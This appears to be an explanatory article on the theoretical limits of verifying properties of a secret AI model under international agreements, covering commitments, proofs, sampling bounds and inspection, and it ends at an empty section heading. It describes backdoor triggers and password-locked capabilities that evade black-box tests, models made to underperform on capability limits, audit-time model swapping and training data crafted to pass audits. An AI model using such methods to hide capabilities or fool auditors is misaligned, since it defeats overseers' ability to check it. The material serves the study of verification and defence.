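# Theoretical Limits on Verifying Properties of a Hidden AI Model

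## The verifier, the owner and the secret model

Verifying a hidden AI model means deciding whether a claim about the model is true when its owner will not show it. The owner makes the claim, and the verifier must decide whether to believe it. Since the 1980s, theoretical computer scientists have studied how a party with limited computing power can check the claims of a more powerful party it does not trust, and much of that work is now relevant to AI.

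Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives a commercial example of the problem. A seller offers a model for $1,000,000 and reports that it is 80% accurate on a set of test examples, and the buyer must decide whether to accept. The buyer could train a comparable model and compare the two, but would then not need the seller, so a useful check has to cost less than training. Rival states trust each other less than a buyer and seller do, and they have more to lose. If an international agreement limits the capabilities AI models are allowed to have, each state needs some assurance about models that the other will never hand over.

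### What the owner is hiding

A model is a function: it takes an input, such as a typed question, and returns an output. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, describe a neural network as a web of simple units joined by links, where each link carries a number, its weight. Every unit $j$ computes a value $a_j$ from the values of the units that feed it:

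$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in G_j} w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

Here $G_j$ is the set of units that feed $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the link from $i$ to $j$, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. For example, if two units with values 2 and 0.5 feed $j$ through links with weights 0.4 and −0.6, the sum is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A common choice of $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves 0.5 unchanged. The computer repeats this step from the input to the output. Training sets the weights. The weights and the architecture (the pattern of units and links) then determine every answer. Language models usually add a random draw when they choose each word, but the model is still a function if the random numbers are counted as part of the input.

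The secret therefore fits in a file. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Anyone who copies the file and knows the architecture has the model.

Companies have a commercial reason to guard the file, because training is expensive and copying is nearly free. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition has also made them less open about their data and architectures. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that even seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs may let an evaluator work out its size and parts of its design. They think non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and on-site document rooms can probably contain such risks between a company and its evaluators. Rival states, however, have no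 common court to enforce a non-disclosure agreement.

States also have military reasons to keep a model secret. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. Three months earlier OpenAI had restricted the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A state with a model of this kind holds something close to a weapon. If it gave the weights to a rival, the rival could use the model against others and learn which of its own systems were exposed.

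### State A, State B and the 35% limit

We will use one example throughout. State B has a model M. B's agreement with State A defines a family of dangerous tasks, a way to draw tasks from it at random, and a scoring rule that gives 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. B says that M solves 30% of the tasks, which is below the agreement's limit of 35%. A must decide whether to believe B.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives claims of this sort an exact form. Let $D$ be the distribution that the tasks come from, $s$ the scoring rule, and $f(x) = s(x, M(x))$ the score of M on task $x$. B claims that the average of $f(x)$ over tasks drawn from $D$ is 0.30. The claim is only about this average, not about M's score on any particular task. The scoring rule can be a program, a human judge or a physical measurement. Both states have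 to fix $D$ and $s$ beforehand, because changing either one changes what the 30% figure means.

A wants a test that accepts if the true rate is 30% or lower and rejects if it is above 35%. The difference between those rates, here $g = 0.05$, is the tolerance gap. For rates inside the gap, the test may accept or reject. Any test that works by sampling tasks needs a nonzero gap, since the number of tasks required grows without limit as the two rates get closer.

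Unlike the seller in Shafer's example, who gains if the model looks better than it is, B gains if M looks worse. B's lie is probably harder to catch than the seller's, because a model can give wrong answers to tasks it could solve but can't give right answers to tasks that are beyond it. B's statement is a score claim, one of five kinds of claim that the parties to such an agreement would need to check.

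### Four kinds of access

How much A can establish depends on what access B gives it. With the most limited form, query access, A can only send inputs and read outputs. Auditors call this black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats it as the normal starting point for an outside regulator, who can get deeper access only if the holder of the model cooperates. If B runs the machine, A is querying whatever B has connected. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider serves a biased model to its users and substitutes an unbiased one during an audit.

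B can also agree to answer challenges. A might ask for M's results on a long list of tasks, then ask for the evidence behind one of them. In the theory of proofs, the party that gives the answers is called the prover. The answers are useful even if A doesn't trust them, because a false answer early in the exchange limits what B can say later without contradicting itself. Couteau and colleagues consider it reasonable to give most of the work to the owner, who benefits from a favourable verdict and usually has far more computing power than the auditor.

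In a stronger arrangement, B also publishes a commitment, a short string that ties B to one set of weights without revealing them. A can then require B's later answers to agree with those weights.

At most, A could receive the model's weights. *zkComposer* (2026) notes that a user who had them could rerun the model and check a response directly. Rerunning a large model takes substantial hardware, which a state could afford. Even with the weights, some properties of M would remain hard to decide.

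The auditing literature divides access differently, into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and "grey-box" has no settled meaning. Charnock and colleagues use it for a limited view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics* uses it for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts but not its internals, and Couteau and colleagues use it for control over the random numbers that generate test questions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures access by the number of a model's hidden layers that the auditor can see. These scales mostly describe how much of the model an auditor can see. They don't account well for challenges and commitments, which can give A evidence about the weights while B keeps them secret.

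### Completeness, soundness and repetition

A test that accepts or rejects a claim needs two guarantees. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability, provided that the owner is honest and follows the procedure. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the owner does. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier can get perfect completeness by accepting every claim or perfect soundness by rejecting every claim. When completeness fails, A accuses B of a breach that B did not commit, and when soundness fails, A overlooks a real one.

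Soundness is demanding because it must hold "whatever the owner does", including tricks that nobody had thought of when the test was designed. The framework of Anchuri and colleagues covers an owner who substitutes a model that behaves very differently from the declared one. For an owner who forges the computation in some other way, they report that the natural attacks they tried all failed, which is encouraging but weaker than a proof.

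A test can still be useful when a single run is quite unreliable, because repeating it shrinks the error quickly. Suppose B gives A a list of results in which half the entries are false, and A checks one entry at random. The check misses the cheat half the time. Twenty independent checks all miss it with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576. A needs more checks when fewer entries are false. If one entry in twenty is false, a single check misses the cheat 95% of the time, and twenty checks still miss it 36% of the time. A would need 270 checks to bring that chance below one in a million.

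In those cases one bad entry is enough to reject the list, since an honest list contains none. Often, though, an honest owner can also fail by chance. Suppose A draws 100 tasks, has M attempt them, and accepts if M solves 32 or fewer. Even if M answers every task as well as it can, this test wrongly rejects a model with a true rate of 30% about three times in ten, and wrongly accepts a model with a true rate of 35% about as often. A can repeat the test with new tasks and use the majority verdict. After 180 runs, or 18,000 tasks, the majority is wrong less than once in a million.

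These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that B cannot predict them. If B knows which twenty entries A will check, it can make those twenty true and falsify others. Couteau and colleagues allow a public lottery to select the set of test questions, but they also require the verifier to use its own fresh randomness, which the owner must not learn before sending the answers under test.

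### Proofs and arguments

In 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea of a proof as a conversation in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. The verifier asks questions and tolerates a very small chance of accepting something false. Cryptographers call a system a "proof" only if its soundness holds against an owner with unlimited computing power, as it does in this model. The soundness of an "argument" holds only against an owner with limited computing power, typically one who cannot break a particular piece of cryptography.

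People settle for arguments because arguments can be very short. Complexity theorists have good reason to believe that, for a wide class of statements, a strict proof cannot be much shorter than the direct evidence, whereas an argument can be a tiny fraction of its length. Anchuri and colleagues note that most proposals for checking a large model's computations rely on short arguments.

The difference matters more when the owner is a state. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. A state that discovered such a weakness first could keep quiet and use it to forge any argument that depended on the broken scheme, whereas a proof in the strict sense would remain sound.

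### Committing to weights with a hash tree

B can build a commitment from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a string of any length into a short one of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). For a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same result. B cuts the file of weights into numbered chunks and hashes each chunk together with a fresh random string. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single string, the root, remains. B publishes the root. The structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree.

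The scheme is binding, meaning that B cannot later present different weights that fit the same root. Changing one weight changes the hash of its chunk and every hash above it, up to the root, unless B can find two inputs with the same hash. Binding assumes that B cannot do this, so any protocol that depends on binding is an argument. The scheme is also hiding, meaning that A learns nothing about the weights from the root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which commits to training records with hashes, attributes hiding to the random string. Without that string, A could hash a guess at the weights and compare the result with the root to learn, for instance, whether M was an unaltered copy of a public model.

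B can open one part of the commitment and keep the rest closed. With eight chunks, B opens chunk 3 by revealing the chunk, its random string and three hashes: the hash of chunk 4, the hash that covers chunks 1 and 2, and the hash that covers chunks 5 to 8. A recomputes the path to the top and compares the result with the published root. With $n$ chunks, an opening takes about $\log_2 n$ hashes. If B splits 70 billion weights into 70,000 chunks of a million each, an opening needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, besides the chunk itself. Each opening reveals a piece of the model. B can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about the committed weights and reveals nothing else.

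Other kinds of commitment rely on other assumptions. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a system for checking the outputs of language models, commits to the weights once, at registration, and reuses that commitment for every later request. Unlike a hash tree, its algebraic scheme needs public parameters, and whoever generates them may know a trapdoor that defeats the scheme. The prototype generated its own parameters, which is adequate for measuring overhead, but real use would require parameters from an authenticated ceremony. Two rival states would have to run that ceremony in a way that both trusted.

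In any of these schemes, a commitment fixes only a string of numbers. B could commit to random bytes, and the root would look no different. B could also commit to a harmless model and run another. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the owner attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. When B updates M, the old commitment no longer matches the model in use, and A has to start again.

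The root also doesn't record how B trained the model. Luck and colleagues show that an owner who sees the audit data before committing can exploit this by crafting training data that makes the finished model score above 99% on the audit and below 30% on fresh examples from the same source, while every cryptographic check still passes. B should therefore commit before A chooses its tasks.

Finally, B may have a second model that it never committed to. A could confirm everything B says about M and still know nothing about the second model, which might solve 60% of the tasks.

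## What an agreement between rival states would need checked

If A checks only M, B's second model escapes notice. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out what else A has to check. They start from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that verifies nuclear agreements, and adapt it to AI chips. Their concern is large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. To show that a state has used none of it to break the rules, a verifier must reach four subgoals:

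- The declared models and their outputs came about as the state says.
- The declared models, data and code have the required properties.
- The state has accounted for all use of its known AI data centres.
- The state has no hidden AI data centres, and no large scattered collection of chips that could replace one.

If all four hold, B cannot have used large-scale computing to break the agreement. But B needs only one gap and will look for the widest. Suppose A would catch a false score 99% of the time but a hidden data centre only 40% of the time. B would then build the data centre, and A's overall chance of catching B would be 40%. The true chance may be lower, because B could spread small violations across several subgoals, a tactic that Baker and colleagues say this rule of thumb ignores.

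### Five claims

The subgoals describe how a state behaves, but a theorem about proofs needs a narrower statement that is true or false of a definite object. In the table, $W$ is the set of weights B has committed to, $M_W$ is the model they determine, and $r$ stands for the random numbers used to produce an answer. The function $b$ equals 1 if an answer is forbidden and 0 otherwise. Several example rules adapt ones that Baker and colleagues list.

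| Claim | What B asserts | Example of a treaty rule | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The output $y$ equals $M_W(x, r)$ | When B gives A's scientists remote use of M, the answers must come from M | Declared models and outputs |
| Training | The declared data and code produced $W$, using at most $C$ operations | No model may learn from weapons data or use more than $C$ operations in training | Declared models and outputs |
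| Score | The average of $s(x, M_W(x))$ over $D$ is at most 0.35 | No model may solve more than 35% of the dangerous tasks | Required properties |
| Absence | $b(x, M_W(x)) = 0$ for every input $x$ | No input may lead a model to give working instructions for a nerve agent | Required properties |
| No other model | B trained and ran nothing relevant beyond what it declared | B must halt all development of more capable models | Known and hidden data centres |

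Identity and training claims fall under the same subgoal but need different evidence. An identity claim concerns one run of a finished model, which may take seconds, while a training claim concerns the months of computation that produced the weights. Training history can matter even if A knows how the model behaves. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that is open to misuse. Its safeguards may never have worked, or someone may have removed them through further training, and A might not be able to tell which from the model's answers.

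A score claim is about M's average over inputs, while an absence claim is about every input. If M gives a forbidden answer to one input in a trillion, its average score barely changes, but the absence claim is false. That input might contain a trigger, a rare or secret feature that switches the model to different behaviour.

The no-other-model claim covers both data-centre subgoals, because B could run a second model in a declared building or a hidden one. It is also the only claim in the table that does not involve $W$. B can commit to a set of weights and then answer questions about them, but it has no way to commit to the contents of every building in its territory.

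Checking most rules means verifying several of these claims at once. If the agreement obliges B to share its best model, A would have to know that the answers come from the declared model, that the model scores as well as B says, and that B is not keeping a better one. Checking the 35% limit likewise requires verifying an identity claim, a no-other-model claim and the score claim.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a similar list, which includes the properties of a training run, the results of evaluations, the uses of a running model, the size and speed of computing resources, and whether a developer carried out specified safety tests and mitigations. If a safety test is a computation, the claim that it was carried out is an identity claim, because B is asserting that a given program ran on the declared model and produced a given result.

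### Why rival states are a hard case

Software engineers have long verified programs, usually ones they control. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes this from checking a system that another party operates, where the verifier sees only what the operator signals. Checking another party's system involves all the same technical difficulties and adds the problem of trust.

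A state is also the most capable operator that A could face. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI models while they run. Fifteen use technology already in commercial production, but none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are judgments, although a second rater who scored a random subset mostly agreed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify many possible agreements, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. The two findings are compatible because Ansari rated what exists now, while the 2025 report includes what states could build.

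B will also want to hide its architecture and training methods, which are valuable and harder to protect than the weights because their descriptions are short. Suppose A's inspection equipment leaks 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, the 140-gigabyte file of weights would take about 35 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. A state may therefore reject a protocol that hides the weights but publishes the architecture, even if a company might accept it.

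AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that such secrecy does not have to come first. It proposes placing inspectors inside laboratories and data centres, where they could question staff and examine hardware by hand. If they also had digital records, they could make an unapproved training run very hard to conceal. This would probably work if states let the inspectors in. The difficulty is political, since the inspectors would see much of what each state wants to hide. Baker and colleagues point out that past arms-control agreements depended on inspection methods that did not leak security secrets.

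False alarms are another constraint. If A makes 1,000 checks a year and each has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest B, A will make about ten false accusations a year and have trouble telling genuine alarms from false ones. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in a year below 1%, A needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 per check. Repetition can achieve this for a score claim with a reasonable tolerance gap. It helps less with small violations, which sampling and approximate measurements may not separate from noise. A refusal to answer is easier to handle because the agreement can define the refusal itself as a breach, much as a verifier in the theory of proofs rejects a prover who does not respond.

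Finally, A has to find a violation while it can still act. Suppose B starts a forbidden training run that will last three months, and each inspection has an independent 60% chance of finding it. One inspection during the run gives A a 60% chance of finding it in time, and three give about a 94% chance. Once the run is over, B can copy a 140-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second link in about 19 minutes. A therefore has months to notice a breach of a rule about training, but may have less than an hour if the rule is about who can use a finished model. A also needs time to respond. In the nuclear case, the IAEA only reports apparent breaches, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves states to decide what to do.

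### Running approved models or training within limits

What the agreement allows determines how many of the five claims A must check and how often. Under one kind of agreement, states may run models from an approved list but may not train new ones. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) calls the checks for such an agreement "inference-only verification", where inference means running a trained model. A could pick some of B's outputs and have them recomputed, or ask for a zero-knowledge proof that an approved model produced them. A would also need to detect computing that B had not declared. Under the other kind, B may keep training within limits, such as a maximum number of operations, and A must check that B stays within them.

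The verifier has less to check under the approved-list regime. A has to check identity claims for B's outputs and a no-other-model claim for everything else. It has to settle score and absence claims only once for each model, before approval. Training claims hardly arise, since no new training is allowed. If B may keep training, A has to check a new training claim for every run and new score and absence claims for every resulting model.

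Ordinary use of a model is also easier to recognise than permitted training. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A very long question of a million tokens takes up about two megabytes, while a training run on a trillion tokens reads a million times as much. A can use that difference in scale to tell ordinary use from a conventional training run, but there is no comparable difference between a training run just inside the limit and one just outside it.

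There is also an economic argument for checking inference. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Tools for checking inference would allow the data centres to reopen, making the treaty less costly for its members. AI 2040, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes building these tools first and adding verified training later.

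In December 2026 Lui warned against putting all or most technical and political effort into this first step, inference-only verification. Lui still considers it useful and accepts that checking training is arguably harder, but checking training could allow some training to continue. This affects which research to do now, because a state that refuses to stop training altogether might still accept a limit, and researchers who had built only the tools for a complete halt would have nothing to offer it.

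A halt on training also does not stop other kinds of progress. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if an agreement delays training runs but not research on better methods, unused improvements will accumulate. Capabilities could then jump when training resumes, and someone could steal the improvements in the meantime. Lifland also notes that auditors would need to check that models serving outside customers were not also doing AI research. An identity check could miss such research because every output could come from an approved model.

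Lifland thinks nearly every such rule requires the verifier to account for all of a developer's computing, because the developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. This applies to both regimes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a version of the second, in which companies may continue research on new capabilities but with a smaller share of their computers (20% instead of 66% in their example). They think their basic auditing method would not withstand determined cheating, and estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. Their scheme relies on detailed logs kept by the companies, which a rival state would have more reason and more means to falsify.

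The approved-list regime is a sensible place to begin, because A would need that regime's two main tools, for checking identity and for detecting undeclared computing, under either regime. It does not cover training claims. If an agreement is to move from halting training to limiting it, research on verifying those claims has to start well before any state wants to permit training again.

### Proposals in late 2026

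Diplomatic proposals are less specific than the technical ones. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that each can check. They treat oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Oversight could involve inspectors, proof could involve cryptographic protocols, and infrastructure could involve monitored chips. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and the paper calls for more research and testing before the two sides settle on any arrangement.

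The five claims show that proofs and inspections complement each other. Inspectors can search a warehouse for undeclared chips, which a proof cannot reveal. They cannot tell which weights the machines hold by looking at them, but a proof can tie an output to committed weights.

Washington already has an AI dialogue with China, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to prepare verification measures. IFP also recommends that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity for verification together. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. For the independent checks, negotiators would still have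 to decide which claims a government must make and what evidence would count.

### Perplexity as a capability limit

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a number that such a claim could refer to. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If $p_t$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position $t$, then over a text of $T$ tokens

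$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The quantity $L$ is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. If a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, so it predicted the text about as well as a random choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's internal source code. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

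Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. A perplexity limit is a score claim in which each token's score is $-\ln p_t$ and the owner must show that the average is high enough. The owner therefore gains by making the model look worse than it is, as B does with the 35% limit.

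A model can easily be made to look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since $-\ln p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, one Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, and a cap on the score of any single token would limit its effect, but subtler tricks would be harder to spot. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the company has hidden, but B would refuse both. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard for companies, which others could improve.

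Perplexity also measures the wrong stage of training for some purposes. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), includes the company's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers can game it easily, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. B also measures the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so A would need a training claim to connect that model to the one B actually uses.

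OpenAI's figures support Kaplan's first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Apart from one larger model, nearly all of the progress over that period came from later training. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to build models with perplexity more than slightly below GPT-4's, OpenAI could have complied and still made most of that progress. The comparison is rough because the models split text into tokens differently and the test set was small.

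### When a verified rule misses its aim

Even a perfectly verifiable limit of that kind could fail to restrict what models can do. Baker and colleagues make the general point that confirming a model used fewer than some number of operations, or scored below some threshold, does not show whether the rule addresses the danger that led states to adopt it. They leave that question to separate research. They also concede that their focus on large-scale computing has a drawback, since a powerful model might be dangerous even when only a few people run it.

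The 35% limit has the same weakness. Suppose M has an independent 30% chance of solving any dangerous task each time it tries. M complies with the agreement, and A could verify this beyond reasonable doubt. But a user who can recognise a correct solution and lets M try ten times will get one about 97% of the time. If the states care about what a determined user could achieve, they should write the number of attempts into the scoring rule before A begins testing.

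## What questions and answers alone can establish

Suppose B gives A only query access to M. A can send M questions and score the answers, but each question takes time and money, so A needs to know how many to send. The query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of questions with which some method can solve it at a stated reliability. A theorist can prove that a number is enough by finding one method that works, but proving that a smaller number is too few requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

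Even when B honestly passes on M's answers unchanged and the model always does its best, some claims take far more questions to establish than others.

### Estimating an average

To check B's score claim, A draws $m$ tasks at random from $D$ and averages M's scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that this average $\bar f$ lies further than $t$ from the true rate $\mu$. It requires independent draws and scores between 0 and 1:

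$$P\big(|\bar f - \mu| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2mt^2}$$

A accepts if the average is at most 32.5%, halfway between the 30% that B declares and the 35% limit. The verdict is then right whenever the average is within $t = 0.025$ of the truth. For A to be right at least 95% of the time, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05, which gives

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.025^2} \approx 2{,}950$$

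Greater precision requires many more tasks, because the number grows as $1/t^2$. If the agreement narrowed the gap from 5 percentage points to half a point, A would need about 295,000 tasks. Greater confidence requires far fewer. At the 5-point gap, about 11,600 tasks bring the chance of a wrong verdict below one in a million. The majority vote over runs of 100 tasks, described earlier, used 18,000 tasks for the same purpose, because each vote records only whether a run passed and not by how much.

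No method does much better than $1/t^2$ if M's scores follow no pattern that A can exploit. If the true rate is 30%, the average over $m$ tasks typically differs from it by about $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/m}$. For 100 tasks, this error is 4.6 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the gap between a compliant model and a forbidden one. A needs 100 times as many tasks to make the error ten times smaller.

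The formula does not include the size of M or the number of possible tasks, so testing a model with a trillion weights takes no more tasks than testing one with a million. The time required depends mostly on how the answers are scored. A program can mark 2,950 answers quickly, but an expert who spends an hour on each would need about a year and a half of full-time work. B can take over some of the scoring if it also proves claims about its answers, but that goes beyond query access.

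### Looking for rare behaviour

Sampling works less well for an absence claim. Suppose M gives a forbidden answer on a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs that A might draw. The chance that $m$ independent draws all miss is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep the chance of a miss below $q$, it is enough to ask

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\varepsilon}$$

questions. For behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs, A needs about 3 million questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At a thousand questions a second, this takes 50 minutes. For behaviour that occurs once in a trillion inputs, it takes 95 years.

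By the same formula, after 3 million clean answers A can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in a million. A still cannot conclude that the rate is zero, as an absence claim requires. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ sequences of just 20 tokens, so no test will cover them all. Sampling in effect replaces the absence claim with a score claim that has a very low limit. That may be enough for some rules, but not if a single set of working instructions for a nerve agent would be a disaster.

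The spot checks on a list of results, described earlier, obey the same arithmetic. If a share $f$ of the entries is false and A checks $k$ of them at random, the chance that A finds at least one false entry is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Finding a bad entry takes fewer questions than measuring a rate, because a single bad entry proves that the rate is above 0%. A needs about 300 questions to tell a rate of 0% from 1%, but about 74,000 to tell 30% from 31% by the method above.

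### Why clever questions may not help

A can choose its questions adaptively, using each answer to decide what to ask next, instead of drawing them at random. This works very well in twenty questions, where a good question rules out half of the remaining possibilities. It could also work on M if inputs close to a trigger produced slightly odd answers that A could follow to the trigger.

If the triggers have no structure, earlier answers don't help A find one. Suppose B makes each input a trigger independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and M answers exactly like a safe model on all other inputs. When A tries an input that is not a trigger, it learns nothing about the other inputs, so the next new input is still a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, however carefully A picks it. The chance that $m$ questions find a trigger is therefore at most $m\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one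 in a million, 100,000 questions have at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger.

A model could compute its triggers from a formula instead of storing a list of them. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) uses a polynomial with $m$ random coefficients. An input is a trigger if the polynomial's value there falls in the lowest share $\varepsilon$ of its range. The values at any $m$ different inputs are independent, so $m$ adaptive questions are no more likely to find a trigger than $m$ questions chosen in advance. To withstand 3 million questions, the model needs 3 million coefficients, which is very few for a model with 70 billion weights.

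### Tests that leave out conditions of use

Srivastava's main concern is how well tests can predict the harm that a model does in use. The proofs compare a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on triggers. Triggers make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs and at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs in use. The harm from each answer is a loss between 0 and 1, and $L$ is the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. If the evaluator draws $m$ test inputs at random, then for at least one of the two models the estimate of the average loss in use will have an expected error of at least

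$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the chance that the sample contains no trigger. In that case the two models give identical answers, so the evaluator has to make the same estimate for both. Since their true losses differ by at least $\delta L$, the estimate is off by at least $\delta L/2$ for one of them. If the two models are equally likely, the expected error without a trigger is therefore at least $\delta L/4$.

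One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include little snow. Suppose one test trip in 1,000 is snowy, the car fails 40 percentage points more often in snow, and the buyer lives where it always snows. After 100 test trips, the expected error is at least 9 percentage points. This bound applies even if nobody hides anything, because the tests only have to leave out conditions that are common in use. The bound weakens once the number of trips is well above 1,000.

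An evaluator who can choose any input is in a better position. For randomly scattered triggers, Srivastava's bound on the expected error is then only

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

$\delta$ is no longer large, because randomly scattered triggers are as rare in use as in tests. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the bound is less than one in a million.

A model can do great harm in deployment and still pass adaptive tests only if someone can produce triggers at will. Srivastava's third theorem assumes that the deployer can do this with a secret key, and that the evaluator has limited computing power and cannot compute the function that the key reverses. Every input the model receives in deployment can then be a trigger, while the evaluator has almost no chance of finding one. Triggers hidden by cryptography can also defeat a verifier who has the weights.

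Srivastava cautions that these are worst cases and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. A is closer to the worst case than most evaluators, since B trains M and has a motive to plant a trigger. B could teach M a password of 64 random bits. M would then solve 30% of the tasks without the password and 60% with it. Each guess by A would have about one chance in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ of being right. B's statement about the average over $D$ would still be true, because the tasks in $D$ do not contain the password.

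### What A gains from knowing the kind of model

A can do much better if it knows that a model belongs to a simple family. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff, and there are a million possible incomes. A can find the cutoff in 20 questions by halving the range each time, and then it knows the model's answer for every customer.

Yan and Zhang had shown that knowing a model's family can reduce the number of questions an auditor needs. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, used the same framework to ask how far this advantage extends. The owner declares the family, answers the auditor's questions honestly, and may later switch to any other model in the family that gives the same answers. The auditor wants questions that leave little room for such a switch to change the demographic parity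 gap, the difference between two groups in how often they get a favourable decision.

The advantage disappears if the model family is rich enough to fit any pattern of answers. One answer then reveals nothing about the others, and Godinot and colleagues prove that no strategy, adaptive or otherwise, beats random sampling. The result also holds for families that can fit any pattern with a limited number of errors. In their experiments with common models for tabular data, the families best able to fit random labels were also the hardest to audit robustly. For simpler families, finding the best questions is computationally intractable, and the one workable approximation involves training many copies of the model.

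Knowing that M is a language model of a certain design does little to reduce the number of questions A must ask, because the family of such models is very rich. It is much harder to guard against B switching models after the test than against sampling error. Yan and Zhang's guarantee for random sampling needs a number of questions proportional to $\ln|H|/t^2$, where $|H|$ is the number of models in the family. For 70 billion two-byte weights, $\ln|H|$ is about 780 billion. A can therefore measure a fixed model with 2,950 tasks, but cannot realistically ask enough questions to guard against a later switch. A commitment to the weights protects better against this, provided B also proves that its answers come from those weights.

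### When the owner alters the answers

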